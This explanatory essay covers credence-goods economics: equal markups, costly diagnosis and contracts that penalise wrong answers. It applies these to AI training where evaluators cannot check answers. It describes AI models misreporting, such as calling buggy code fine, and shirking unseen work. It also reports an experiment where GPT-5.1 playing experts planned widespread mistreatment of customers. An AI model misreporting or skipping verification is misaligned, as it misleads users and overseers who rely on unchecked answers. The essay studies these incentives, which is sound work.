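# Why paying the same for every answer removes the reason to lie and also the reason to work

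## Experts whose advice cannot be checked, and pay that ignores the answer

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was what he needed. Car repair is the standard example. If a mechanic recommends an expensive repair for an overheating car and the car then runs well, the driver still does not know whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. If the garage earns the same profit on both repairs, the mechanic has no reason to lie about which one the car needs. But she also has no reason to inspect the car, since guessing earns her as much and takes less time.

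Economists began studying experts' lying in the 1970s and their effort to find the right answer somewhat later. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) points out that most of their models assume the expert gets a correct diagnosis without any effort. Lying and lack of effort are also problems in the training of AI systems, where people or other programs reward answers that they cannot fully check.

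The term itself comes from Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. They added it to an older classification of goods, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate with everyday purchases. Petrol is an ordinary good, whose properties everybody knows. Clothes are search goods, which people inspect before buying, and wine is an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. With a credence good he never learns. (Some writers also use the term for goods with a hidden property, such as organic food. That buyer knows what he wants and cannot see whether he got it, which is a different problem with different remedies.)

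The expert is someone who can find the right answer and makes a recommendation, such as a mechanic, a doctor, or an AI system under training. The evaluator pays or rewards the expert but cannot fully check the answer. Diagnosis is the work of finding the right answer, and it usually takes effort that the evaluator does not see.

Bad advice can harm the customer in two directions. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer take the case of a leaking cooler in a car. If the car needs a new cooler and the mechanic replaces only the gasket, the leak comes back; this is undertreatment, a service too small to solve the problem. If a new gasket would have done and the mechanic replaces the whole cooler, that is overtreatment, and the customer has paid for more than he needed. (Billing for a cooler while fitting a gasket is a third kind of fraud, overcharging.)

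These words describe what the customer receives, not how the expert produced the advice. An expert misreports by knowing the right answer and giving another, and shirks by giving an answer without having done the diagnosis. Either can lead to the same unnecessary cooler, and it is often impossible to tell from data on outcomes which occurred. In one field experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. The experimenters counted all 50 as fraud, but that count does not distinguish dentists who saw healthy teeth and lied from those who barely looked.

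### Two problems, two treatments

Much of the later work starts from a model in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006). Each customer has either a minor or a major problem and knows only the probability *h* that it is major. A cheap treatment, which costs the expert *k*₁ to provide, fixes only a minor problem. An expensive treatment, which costs *k*₂, fixes either. The customer gains a value *v* if his problem is fixed and nothing otherwise. Three of the four combinations of need and treatment leave him satisfied, so satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice. He can detect only undertreatment, where he gets the cheap treatment for a major problem and the problem remains.

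In the game, the expert first posts a price for each treatment, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The customer reads the prices and decides whether to come in. If he does, the expert diagnoses him, recommends a treatment, provides it and collects the price.

The model makes four assumptions. All customers have the same *h* and the same *v*. After a diagnosis, a customer must go through with the treatment, as a car owner more or less must once the mechanic has taken the engine apart. The customer can verify which treatment he received, for example by asking for the replaced part, so the expert cannot overcharge him. No liability rule protects him, so the expert keeps the money even if the cheap repair fails.

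In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the expert's diagnosis is always correct, and the customer pays a fee that covers her time. She cannot take the fee and skip the inspection. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention in a footnote the case where nobody can observe the expert's effort, and set it aside as less specific to credence goods. That is fair for their purposes, but it means that experts in the model can misreport and cannot shirk.

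### Why only equal markups work

The markup on a treatment is its price minus what it costs the expert to provide. According to Lemma 1 of the paper, under the conditions above, experts post equal markups (*p*₁ − *k*₁ = *p*₂ − *k*₂) and every customer gets the treatment he needs.

Suppose an expert at a garage has posted her prices and knows what is wrong with a customer's car. She earns *p*₁ − *k*₁ if she sells the cheap treatment and *p*₂ − *k*₂ if she sells the expensive one, where *p* is the price and *k* is her cost. Neither markup depends on the customer's problem, so if one is larger, she sells that treatment to everybody, whatever her diagnosis. If the markups are equal, she has no financial reason to prefer either treatment.

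Numbers make the size of the effect visible. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter used *v* = 10, *k*₁ = 2, *k*₂ = 6 and *h* = ½ in their laboratory markets. Leave out the diagnosis fee, hold the cheap price at 5, and vary the expensive one:

| Price of expensive treatment | Markup on cheap / expensive | What the expert sells | Customer's average gain | Expert's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
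| 8 | 3 / 2 | always the cheap one | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 / 3 | the one he needs (by assumption) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 / 4 | always the expensive one | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A surplus of 6 is the first-best, the most the two parties could share if the customer knew everything the expert knows. Raising or lowering the price of the expensive treatment by one unit destroys a third or a half of that surplus. The expert treats customers honestly at only one value of this price, and the customer's expected gain jumps there and drops again just beyond it.

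An expert has a reason to choose equal markups, even though she earns more in the table by charging 10 and overtreating, because the customer can read her price list. He works out which treatment she will push, and stays away unless the deal is still worth it to him. A monopolist can raise her prices until she takes the whole surplus, so she wants the surplus to be as large as possible. With these numbers, and a customer who would otherwise get nothing, she can earn at most 6 per customer under equal markups, 4 under prices that favour the expensive treatment and 3 under prices that favour the cheap one. Where several experts compete, any expert who posts unequal markups loses her customers to a rival with equal markups, and competition then pushes the common markup down to zero.

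Dulleck and Kerschbamer see traces of this in real trades. Insurance brokers and travel agents earn similar margins on everything they sell, and many garages set a standard time for each job and charge one hourly rate. But one hourly rate gives the same margin per hour, so a longer job still brings in more money in total. This gives the garage a reason to favour longer repairs unless it is full and could sell the extra hours to another customer.

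### The assumption inside the result

At equal markups the expert earns 3 whether she provides the right treatment or the wrong one, so she has no reason in the model to choose the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert provides the right treatment, and that everybody knows she will.

They acknowledge how much depends on this assumption. Without it, there are other equilibria in which customers believe that experts with equal markups deliberately mistreat them. They call such beliefs implausible, arguing that a little guilt about giving the wrong treatment would have the same effect as the assumption, provided the guilt is too small to outweigh the money. That is a reasonable defence when the diagnosis is free, because even faint guilt breaks a tie. Once the diagnosis costs the expert something, faint guilt is no longer enough, and equal markups fail.

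Even when diagnosis is free, the assumption describes only some people. When sellers in the earlier laboratory markets set their own prices and customers could verify the treatment, fewer than 5% of transactions had equal markups. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2017), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, then ran new markets in which the computer set the prices, to see what sellers did when they earned the same from either treatment. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earned 2 whichever treatment she provided. In the two versions of the experiment, sellers undertreated 10% and 24% of the customers with a major problem, and overtreated 33% and 53% of those with a minor one.

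Equal markups did limit undertreatment, which jumped to between 74% and 78% when the price of the cheap treatment rose from 4 to 5 and made that treatment more profitable. Overtreatment persisted, and Kerschbamer and colleagues have a good explanation for it. At prices of 4 and 8, a customer with a minor problem who gets the cheap treatment earns 6, while the seller earns 2. If the seller provides the expensive treatment instead, both earn 2. A seller who dislikes earning less than the customer can therefore close the gap without losing money, just as a kind seller can provide the right treatment without losing money.

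The main finding was that fewer than a quarter of sellers (13 of the 53 whom the experimenters could classify) fitted the textbook assumption that sellers put money first and use the customer's interest only to break ties. Another 13 gave the right treatment even when it cost them money, so they would also be honest at equal markups. About half of these sellers would therefore behave as Lemma 1 requires. The other half included 13 who disliked unequal payoffs, a few with spiteful or more unusual preferences, and nine who showed no consistent wish to help or harm the customer.

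In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran this market with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, playing both the experts and the customers. In one condition, customers could verify the treatment and the experts were instructed only to maximise their own payoff. Their prices in one-off markets averaged 5 and 9, the equal-markup pair in the table above, but they still planned to mistreat customers on a wide scale, and no customers came to them. When the experts were instructed to maximise the joint payoff of expert and customer, the mistreatment almost disappeared. Average prices can hide individual markets with unequal markups, so this is not a clean test of what a model does when exactly indifferent. It does suggest that nobody should assume an indifferent model will treat customers well, and that in this case good treatment had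 to come from the prompt.

### From the garage to the training run

The payoffs in those simulations were only text in a prompt, but in training the reward changes the model itself. The comparison with expert markets is most useful for understanding training, but that is also where it fits least well.

When the expert is an AI model, its answer is the recommendation and the reward is the price. The evaluator is a human rater or a reward model, a second network that imitates raters' judgements so that a person need not read every answer. Diagnosis is whatever computation would settle the question, such as working through a derivation, running the code or looking up the source. The model misreports if it finds a bug in a program and says the program is fine, and it shirks if it says so without testing the program.

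Many AI answers are credence goods, though most of the difficulty goes away when the evaluator can check the answer, as when a test suite settles whether code works. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, treats a language model that people use as their main source of expert knowledge as an expert whose competence they cannot adequately judge. An MIT Sloan article describes companies whose AI systems write more code than any individual can realistically audit, and which often ship it anyway. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the same argument about AI safety research, where many tasks have no clear test of success and an AI's systematic errors could pass unnoticed.

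In reinforcement learning, the kind of training at issue, the model produces an answer, partly by chance, and the evaluator scores it. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These small changes add up over many thousands of rounds. If every answer scores the same, the adjustments don't depend on which answers were right.

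A new engine costs the mechanic more to provide than an oil change, so she must charge different prices to earn equal profits. A model needs about the same effort to write "the program has a bug" as "the program is fine", so for a model equal markups mean the same reward for either answer. Both are cases of answer-independent pay, which is pay whose net value to the expert is the same whatever answer is given. The model's effort does vary in the work before the answer, but this matters only if training penalizes that effort, for example by deducting reward for long reasoning.

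The market half of Lemma 1 does not apply to training either. Experts in a market arrive at equal markups because customers read the price list and leave if it is bad. In training, the evaluator sets the rewards, and the model cannot look for better ones or refuse them. So the lemma gives no reason to expect fair rewards to emerge by themselves in training.

The main difference between the mechanic and a model in training is that the mechanic wants money and chooses her advice to get it, while the model does not necessarily want anything. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is better understood as the thing that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" than as a payment the agent seeks, and that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. A forum discussion titled *When is reward ever the optimization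 target* includes the objection that training can build a second learning process inside the model, which may well pursue reward.

Whether a model seeks reward or is only reshaped by it matters less than one might expect when pay ignores the answer. A model that did seek reward would, like the indifferent mechanic, gain nothing from either telling the truth or lying. A model that is only reshaped by reward would receive no consistent push towards either. The mechanic's choice then depends on conscience or envy, while the model's depends on whatever habits it had before the training run began.

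## Theory: why equal pay for every answer stops an expert from investigating

Equal markups keep an expert honest about a diagnosis she already has, but they give her no reason to make a diagnosis that takes effort the customer cannot see.

Bester and Dahm (2018), in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, proved this for a fairly general version of the market. In their model, a diagnosis takes the expert effort *c*, and nobody else can observe whether she makes that effort. For a doctor, *c* may be the time she could have spent on another patient. The diagnosis gives her a signal that is correct with probability σ, which is above one half but may be below one, so even a diligent expert can be wrong. If she skips the diagnosis, she knows only what the customer knows, which is the probability *h* that his problem is major.

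In their model, the customer can also return for the expensive treatment if the cheap one fails, as a patient whose knee still hurts after injections may return for surgery. Only the customer knows whether the cheap treatment worked, and no court can establish whether a knee hurts. The price of the cheap treatment can therefore depend on what he reports, but not on whether the report is true.

### The proof

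Under equal markups, the customer pays the cost of the treatment he receives plus a fixed markup, which Bester and Dahm call *k*. (This *k* is a profit, unlike the treatment costs *k*₁ and *k*₂ in the earlier model.) If the cheap treatment fails and the expert must also provide the expensive one, the price covers the cost of both. She therefore earns *k* whatever happens, before subtracting any effort cost.

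She has three strategies worth considering:

- She can sell the expensive treatment without a diagnosis, and earn *k*.
- She can try the cheap treatment without a diagnosis and follow up with the expensive one if it fails. Her expected profit is (1 − *h*)*k* + *hk* = *k*.
- She can diagnose the problem and follow the signal. She earns *k* if the signal is right and *k* if it is wrong, but she has spent *c*, so she is left with *k* − *c*.

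She is willing to diagnose only if *k* − *c* is at least *k*. Since *c* cannot be negative in the model, it must be zero. All three strategies then earn *k*, and she is willing to diagnose only in the weak sense that an indifferent mechanic is willing to be honest. Equal markups therefore induce diagnosis if and only if diagnosis is free, which is Proposition 4 of the paper.

Bester and Dahm reach this result by substituting the prices into two inequalities, one for each way of guessing, and both reduce to the condition that *c* is no greater than zero. The shorter route makes it easier to see that the result doesn't depend on the probability of a major problem or the accuracy of the diagnosis. Bester and Dahm point out that the argument also holds for any number of problems and treatments, because an expert who recovers her costs plus a constant earns the same from every way of choosing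 treatments. The size of the markup doesn't matter either, since doubling it would increase the expert's earnings without making her more careful.

If an expert earns the same profit from every treatment, she has no reason to lie about which one is needed, but she also has no reason to find out. A diagnosis is useful only for choosing a treatment, and choosing better does not raise her profit.

### A worked example

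Suppose minor and major problems are equally likely. The cheap treatment costs the expert 20 to provide and the expensive one 60, and a cure is worth 100 to the customer. A diagnosis costs the expert 5 and is always right. There is no second attempt. With a markup of 10 on each treatment, the prices are 30 and 70.

| What the expert does | Expert's profit | Customer's average gain | Total surplus |
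|---|---|---|---|
| Always sells the expensive treatment, no diagnosis | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Always sells the cheap treatment, no diagnosis | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Diagnoses and sells the treatment he needs | 5 | 50 | 55 |

The expert earns 10 by guessing and 5 by diagnosing, so she guesses. A diagnosis would have raised the surplus from 40, under the best guess, to 55. It would have cost her 5 and benefited the customer by 20, but she would have received none of that benefit.

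A purely selfish expert does not care which way she guesses, but her customers can notice a wrong guess only when she sells them the cheap treatment. If she sells it to everybody, half of them still have their problem afterwards. If she sells everybody the expensive treatment, they are all cured, but half of them have paid 70 to fix a problem that the cheap one would have fixed for 30.

Charging an upfront fee for the diagnosis doesn't give the expert a reason to diagnose, because she collects the fee even if she guesses. If the customer pays 5 up front, the expert earns 15 by guessing and 10 by diagnosing, so she still earns 5 more by guessing.

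### Unequal markups make it worse

Equal markups don't get the customer a diagnosis, and a higher markup on one treatment gives the expert even less reason to investigate. Suppose the markup is 20 on the cheap treatment and still 10 on the expensive one. The expert now sells the cheap treatment to everybody and earns 20. If she diagnosed and treated customers honestly, she would earn the average of 20 and 10, less 5 for the effort, which is 10. Diligence therefore costs her 10, up from 5 when the markups were equal. The same happens if the expensive treatment carries the larger markup, except that she then overtreats.

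No other pair of prices does better than equal markups. An expert who diagnoses and follows the result earns an average of the two markups, while an expert who guesses can collect the larger one every time. The average can't exceed the larger markup, so diagnosing always loses her at least *c*, and any gap between the markups adds to the loss. Equal markups are therefore the least bad option, because they limit the loss to *c*.

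Could the price depend on whether the customer says he was cured? Without a second attempt, this does not help. If he pays less after reporting a failure, a cured customer will report a failure. If he pays more after reporting one, a customer who is still ill will say he is fine, since he has no further treatment to gain by complaining. The two prices have to be the same for him to report truthfully, and then the expert's pay depends on the treatment alone. Bester and Dahm's general condition confirms it. Some set of payments can induce diagnosis only if

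*c* ≤ *h*(1 − *h*)(2σ − 1)δ*T*

where *T* is the cost of the expensive treatment and δ measures how well a later cure substitutes for an immediate one. If waiting costs nothing, δ is 1. If a second attempt is worthless, δ is 0, the whole right-hand side is 0, and no payment that depends on the treatment and the customer's word will buy a costly diagnosis. (Where δ is positive there is some room, and contracts that make the expert bear the cost of her own failures can use it.)

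The customer has a problem here partly because nobody can verify his complaint. If a court can establish that a treatment failed, it can make the expert compensate the customer. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues note in *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) that without such compensation, a selfish expert will not pay for even a perfect diagnosis, whatever the two prices are.

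When diagnosis is worth having but no contract can secure it, Bester and Dahm conclude that the customer should stop asking for advice. In the example, where the odds of a minor problem are even, he should order the expensive treatment from the expert without a diagnosis, which yields the surplus of 40.

### The older result about wages

Economists already knew a simpler version of this. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied a worker whose employer sees the outcome of the work but not the effort. Bester and Dahm note in a footnote that their argument is the same as the standard one for such a worker on a constant wage.

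In Holmström's model the worker chooses an effort level *a*, which costs him *V*(*a*) in discomfort. The outcome *x* is partly luck, and more effort shifts the odds towards better outcomes. If the employer pays *s*(*x*) for outcome *x*, and *U* is the value the worker puts on money, he works up to the point where a little more effort brings in as much as it costs him:

∫ *U*(*s*(*x*)) *f*ₐ(*x*, *a*) d*x* = *V*′(*a*)

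Here *f*ₐ is the change in the probability of each outcome when he works slightly harder. If the wage is constant, *U* is the same for every outcome and comes out of the integral, leaving the sum of all the changes in probability. That sum is zero, because probabilities add up to one however hard he works. The left side is then zero and the right side is positive, so he cuts his effort as far as he can.

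Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. With his numbers, an employer who could watch the repairman would pay him a flat ¼ and have him work at an effort level of 1. If she cannot watch him and still pays a flat ¼, his best effort level is 0. If she pays by running time, on a scale that rises faster the longer the machine lasts, he works at ½. His effort stays below 1 because he dislikes risk and the machine can break down early even after a good repair.

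The repairman's employer can use how long the machine runs as evidence of how hard he worked. The car owner has no such evidence, because after an expensive repair the car would run whether or not the mechanic had looked at it first. The employer also does not need flat pay to keep the repairman honest, because she is not relying on him for advice. The car owner does rely on the mechanic's advice, so he has a reason to pay the same amount whatever the mechanic recommends.

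Holmström makes the same convenient assumption as the credence-goods economists, that a worker who is indifferent does what the employer would prefer. The assumption doesn't apply under a flat wage, because the worker finds not working more comfortable than working and so isn't indifferent.

In practice, many people on flat pay work hard. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström says that most employees of firms are on fixed pay and that a worker needs a financial inducement only for effort beyond some base level. He also gives a reason to keep pay flat. If a salesperson divides her time between making sales, which the firm can count, and protecting the firm's reputation, which it cannot measure, a commission on sales draws her time away from the reputation. Where both tasks are essential and compete for the same hours, the best contract pays no commission,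 and she will still do some of both as long as she would rather be working than idle.

The same allowance applies to the expert. A mechanic who likes puzzles may enjoy the first ten minutes under the bonnet, and she will do that much even for a customer who pays equal markups. The cost *c* is best read as covering only the part of the diagnosis she would rather not do. For some experts that part may be small, but it could easily be the part that settles a difficult case.

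### How costly diagnosis entered the literature

Economists studied how to pay someone to become informed before they applied the question to credence goods. In *Delegated Expertise*, Demski and Sappington (1987) studied costly diagnostic effort outside the kind of market described here. In a companion paper of the same year, *Hierarchical Regulatory Control*, they considered a self-interested regulator who oversees a monopoly on behalf of consumers or Congress. The regulator needs an incentive to learn enough about the firm to control it, and they worked out how far it is worth distorting the firm's behavior to provide that incentive.

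In research on credence goods, this problem first appeared as an objection to separating diagnosis from treatment. Darby and Karni had suggested the separation because an expert who does not sell the repair gains nothing by recommending an unnecessary one. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, warned that it would raise "new problems regarding the proper incentives for the diagnostician". In the worked example, an independent inspector paid a flat 15 per car has no stake in either repair, but she nets 15 if she guesses and 10 if she looks. A flat fee gives her no more reason to look than equal markups give a mechanic, so separation helps only if her fee depends on more than giving an answer.

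Most theorists then built models in which the problem does not arise. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2009), in *Experts vs. discounters*, sorted the earlier models into those where diagnosis takes no special effort and those where customers can observe the effort and pay for it. Wolinsky's 1993 model is in the second group. Their own paper was one of the exceptions. An experimental paper with the same main title, by Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), lists only four theoretical papers on credence goods in which experts decide whether to become informed. Theorists also still generally assume that diagnosis is perfectly accurate, as Liu, Rasch and colleagues (2025) observe in *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services*.

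### How much conscience it takes

The usual defence of equal markups is that a little guilt is enough to make an indifferent expert honest. To work out how much guilt would also make her do the diagnosis, suppose she maximises her own profit plus *w* times the customer's gain, which is how Balafoutas and colleagues model a kind expert in their theoretical paper. A selfish expert has *w* = 0, and one who cares about the customer as much as herself has *w* = 1.

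An expert in the worked example who has already done the diagnosis earns a markup of 10 from either treatment. A customer with a minor problem gains 70 from the cheap treatment and 30 from the expensive one. A customer with a major problem gains 30 from the expensive treatment and loses 30 on the cheap one, which does not help him. Since the expert earns the same either way, any *w* above zero, however small, makes her choose correctly. Balafoutas and colleagues get the same result in their model, where diagnosis is free. With equal markups and a perfect signal, the selfish expert is indifferent and every kinder one strictly prefers to be honest.

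Before any diagnosis, the expert has to decide whether to make one. If she does, she values the outcome at 5 + 50*w*. If she skips it and makes the guess that is better for the customer, she values the outcome at 10 + 30*w*. She does the work only if 20*w* is at least 5, so *w* has to be at least 0.25. An expert with *w* = 0.1 would report a diagnosis honestly if she had made one, but she chooses to guess instead.

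At equal markups, the threshold for *w* is always the cost of the diagnosis divided by the customer's gain from it. A diagnosis makes the expert and customer better off in total whenever the customer's gain exceeds the expert's cost, but an expert with *w* = 0.25 investigates only when the gain is at least four times the cost, and one with *w* = 0.1 only when it is at least ten times the cost.

The customer's gain depends on how open the question was to begin with. Keep everything else in the example and change only the probability of a major problem:

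| Probability of a major problem | Better guess | Customer's gain from a diagnosis | Conscience needed (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | cheap | 6 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | either | 24 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | expensive | 20 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | expensive | 8 | 0.63 |

A diagnosis is worth its cost of 5 in every row. But an expert needs a much stronger conscience to check a case that looks routine than one that could go either way. A moderately kind expert will therefore investigate the puzzling cases but not the ones that look routine, even when they aren't routine.

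The parameters of Balafoutas and colleagues' experiment imply higher thresholds than the worked example. The treatments again cost 20 and 60, but a perfect diagnosis costs the expert 10, and the customer gains 24 from it at equal markups. That puts the threshold at about 0.42. It rises to 0.61 when the expensive treatment has the higher markup, because an expert who diagnoses then gives up some markup as well as the effort. Laboratory experiments are needed to find out what share of real experts care that much.

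Insurance can make the threshold impossible to reach. If an insurer pays the bill, the customer in the worked example gets his 100 from the expensive treatment whether or not he needed it, so a diagnosis doesn't benefit him. Selling him the expensive treatment blindly is worth 10 + 100*w* to the expert, and diagnosing him first is worth 5 + 100*w*, so the expert skips the diagnosis whatever the value of *w*. Balafoutas and colleagues likewise predict that in their experiment, with full insurance and equal markups, even very altruistic experts buy no information. Such an expert would have to care about the insurer's money as well as the patient to have a reason to diagnose.

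## Theory: contracts that make a wrong answer costly to the expert

An expert without much conscience will diagnose only if guessing costs her money. Under equal markups it never does, because the customer pays for the follow-up when a cheap treatment fails. In Bester and Dahm's contract, the price of the cheap treatment includes the expensive one, in case the customer turns out to need it. An expert who wrongly guesses that a problem is minor then has to fix it at her own expense.

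### One price that includes the second attempt

As before, *T* is the cost of the expensive treatment, *h* is the probability that the problem is major, and *k* is a constant profit. Let *t* be the cost of the cheap treatment. The discount factor δ measures how much a later cure is worth compared with an immediate one, and it scales down later costs in the same way. Under Proposition 3 of the paper, the customer pays:

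- *T* + *k* if the expert chooses the expensive treatment at once
- *t* + *h*δ*T* + *k* if she chooses the cheap treatment, whether or not it works, and she must provide the expensive one free of charge if it fails

The term *h*δ*T* is the average cost of the follow-up when an expert tries the cheap treatment on everybody. It works like an insurance premium, because she collects it from every customer who gets the cheap treatment but pays for a follow-up only when one of them comes back. The markups are still equal, but they are measured over the cost she expects before looking at the customer, so guessing earns her *k* with either treatment. If she diagnoses first, she can sell the cheap treatment only to people who won't come back, and keep the premium.

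In the worked example, minor and major problems are equally likely, the treatments cost 20 and 60, and a diagnosis costs 5 and is always right. If a second attempt is possible and waiting for it causes no loss (δ = 1), then with *k* = 10 the expensive treatment costs the customer 70, and the cheap one costs 20 + 30 + 10 = 60 on average, including any follow-up.

| What the expert does | Her profit on a minor problem | Her profit on a major problem | Average profit after paying for any diagnosis |
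|---|---|---|---|
| Sells everybody the expensive treatment | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tries the cheap treatment on everybody | 40 | −20 | 10 |
| Diagnoses and sells the right treatment | 40 | 10 | 20 |

Diagnosing now earns the expert twice as much as guessing, and the contract also gives her a reason to report her findings honestly. If the problem is minor, she earns 40 by saying so and 10 by selling the expensive treatment. If it is major, she earns 10 by saying so and loses 20 by trying the cheap treatment. Either lie costs her 30, so there is no need to assume that an expert who earns the same either way would tell the truth.

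Bester and Dahm prove that, with two treatments and two possible findings, any payments that make the diagnosis worth the effort also give the expert a reason to report the finding honestly, because an expert who planned to ignore the finding would not work to get it. They warn that this argument does not carry over to longer lists of treatments. An expert with five treatments to choose from might do the diagnosis, report three of the findings honestly and lie about the other two.

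### How much diagnosis the contract can buy

To see how large *c*, the cost of the diagnosis, can be, compare an expert who diagnoses with one who sells everybody the expensive treatment. Her diagnosis is right with probability σ. With probability (1 − *h*)σ she correctly finds a minor problem, sells the cheap treatment and keeps the premium *h*δ*T*. With probability *h*(1 − σ) she mistakes a major problem for a minor one, and the follow-up costs her (1 − *h*)δ*T* more than the premium she collected. Subtracting the expected loss from the expected gain gives the most she will spend:

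*c* ≤ *h*(1 − *h*)(2σ − 1)δ*T*

This is the general limit from the previous section, so no other payments based on the treatment and the customer's report can get the expert to make a more expensive diagnosis. In the example, the limit is ½ × ½ × 1 × 1 × 60 = 15. If the diagnosis were right only 90% of the time, the limit would be 12.

Proposition 5 of the paper compares this limit with what a diagnosis is worth. If delay costs nothing, some contract can induce every diagnosis worth having, but with any cost of delay, there are worthwhile diagnoses that no such contract can induce.

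With δ = 1 in the example, a diagnosis is worth at most 10, since the alternative is to try the cheap treatment on everybody, which wastes 20 on half of them. At the prices of 70 and 60, the expert would spend up to 15 on a diagnosis, so she diagnoses somewhat too often. A single price for a cure, whatever the treatment, induces exactly the right amount of diagnosis. At a price of 65, she earns 5 by always selling the expensive treatment, 15 by always trying the cheap one first, and 25 − *c* by diagnosing, so she diagnoses whenever *c* is below 10.

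An expert paid a single price keeps whatever she doesn't spend on treatment, so she profits from finding the cheapest treatment that will work. This makes a single price different from the answer-independent pay that caused the trouble, though the two may look alike. Equal markups make her indifferent between treatments because they refund her costs.

Health systems already use similar contracts. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays hospitals a set amount per case. Bester and Dahm also cite a 2012 proposal for one price covering a heart bypass operation and all related care for 90 days, including any return to hospital, which its proposers likened to a warranty. Bester and Dahm argue that such payments give doctors a reason to find out what is wrong before choosing a treatment, whereas the usual argument for them is that they hold down spending.

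The threat of a free follow-up works only if dissatisfied customers come back. Some patients move away, give up, or lose confidence and see another doctor. In the example with prices of 70 and 60, the expert keeps a profit of 40 each time the cheap treatment fails and the patient never returns. If more than a third of the patients whose cheap treatment failed stay away, she earns more by trying it on everybody than by diagnosing.

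The customer also has to stay with the expert after hearing the diagnosis. Once he knows his problem is minor, he could buy the cheap treatment from someone who charges little more than its cost of 20, instead of paying her 60. Bester and Dahm rule this out by assuming he has committed to whatever treatment she selects.

### Why the customer's word limits the contract

Now suppose δ = 0.5. A cure on the second attempt is then worth only 50 to the customer, and a follow-up that costs 60 later counts as 30 today. The cheap treatment now costs him 20 + 15 + 10 = 45. If the expert sells it to everybody, she earns 25 on a minor problem and loses 5 on a major one, which again averages 10. If she diagnoses, she earns 17.5 − *c* on average, so she is willing to diagnose only if *c* is at most 7.5.

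Without a diagnosis, the two parties can get a surplus of at most 40, by either guess. With one, they get 60 − *c*, so the diagnosis is worth having up to a cost of 20. The contract still works at the original cost of 5. At a cost of 12, a diagnosis would raise the surplus from 40 to 48, but no payment based on the treatment and the customer's report will get the expert to do it. If the case is urgent or the treatment is irreversible, δ is 0 and the limit falls to zero, as it did without a second attempt.

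A delay before the follow-up makes a wrong guess worse for the customer, who has to wait, but makes the follow-up less expensive for the expert in today's money. The expert would take more care if the customer paid her less after a failure. But only the customer knows whether the treatment failed, so a discount for failure would again tempt him to report one when he has been cured.

For the customer to report honestly in Bester and Dahm's model, he must pay at least as much after reporting a failure as after reporting a success, and the difference must be no more than the second treatment is worth to him. The best contract that meets this condition charges him the same in both cases, so Proposition 3 gives only one price for the cheap treatment.

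Employers face the same problem when they base bonuses on their own private judgement of an employee's work. An employer keeps any bonus she withholds, so she has a reason to call good work bad. Economists noticed in the 1980s that such a contract needs payments to a third party (Lang, 2023). According to *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (Macleod, 2003), the best contract also varies pay less than it would if performance were verifiable.

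The free follow-up partly avoids this problem because it costs the expert 60 to provide but is worth nothing to a customer who is already cured. Bester and Dahm also assume that it does him no harm, which makes false complaints easier in their model than they often are in practice. Few patients would have an unnecessary operation to save on the bill, so the condition is probably too strict for surgery, though it seems about right for car repairs.

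### Paying for verified results

If a court or another outsider can verify whether a treatment worked, the customer's honesty no longer matters. Bester and Dahm show that the first-best can then be achieved with a simple contract in which the customer pays the expert the full value of the result minus a fixed amount.

In the example with δ = 0.5, suppose he keeps 30. He pays 70 for an immediate cure, whichever treatment achieves it, and 20 for a cure on the second attempt, which is worth only 50 to him. He gains 30 either way, so the expert gets all the benefit of a better decision. She earns 10 from either guess and 30 − *c* from diagnosing, so she is willing to spend up to 20 on the diagnosis, which is exactly what it is worth.

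Nobody has to observe her effort, or even which treatment she chose. But somebody other than the customer must be able to tell whether the first attempt worked, since he could otherwise save 50 by claiming it had failed. That is feasible for a car that will not start or a disease with an objective test, but much harder for pain.

In *Experts vs. discounters*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer use verified failure in a similar way. Their experts diagnose for free, sell the expensive treatment at cost and make their profit on the cheap one, but they owe the customer something if the cheap one fails. With the example's numbers, an expert who only covers her costs would charge 60 for the expensive treatment and 30 for the cheap one. She earns 10 on each cheap treatment, which half of her customers buy, and this covers the cost of diagnosing every customer at 5 each. The expensive treatment must earn her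 no profit at these prices, or she could sell it to everyone and skip the diagnosis.

A verified-outcome contract may also require the expert to pay the customer. When δ is 0, a failed treatment is worth nothing to the customer, so he still gets his 30 only if the expert pays it. Bester and Ouyang (2018), in *Optimal Procurement of a Credence Good Under Limited Liability*, study an expert who cannot pay penalties, so every payment to him must be zero or more. In their model, the diagnosis is free, but the customer cannot see which treatment he gets. Even the right treatment sometimes fails, so a failure does not prove that the expert cheated.

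If penalties are ruled out, the customer can get the expensive treatment only by promising the expert a bonus for success that is large enough to persuade her to provide it, and part of that bonus is pure profit for her. To save money, he orders the expensive treatment less often than he should, which leads to too much undertreatment. The model doesn't include costly effort, but a limit on penalties probably weakens effort too, because the verified-outcome contract relies on the expert losing money when she guesses wrong.

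### Separating diagnosis from treatment

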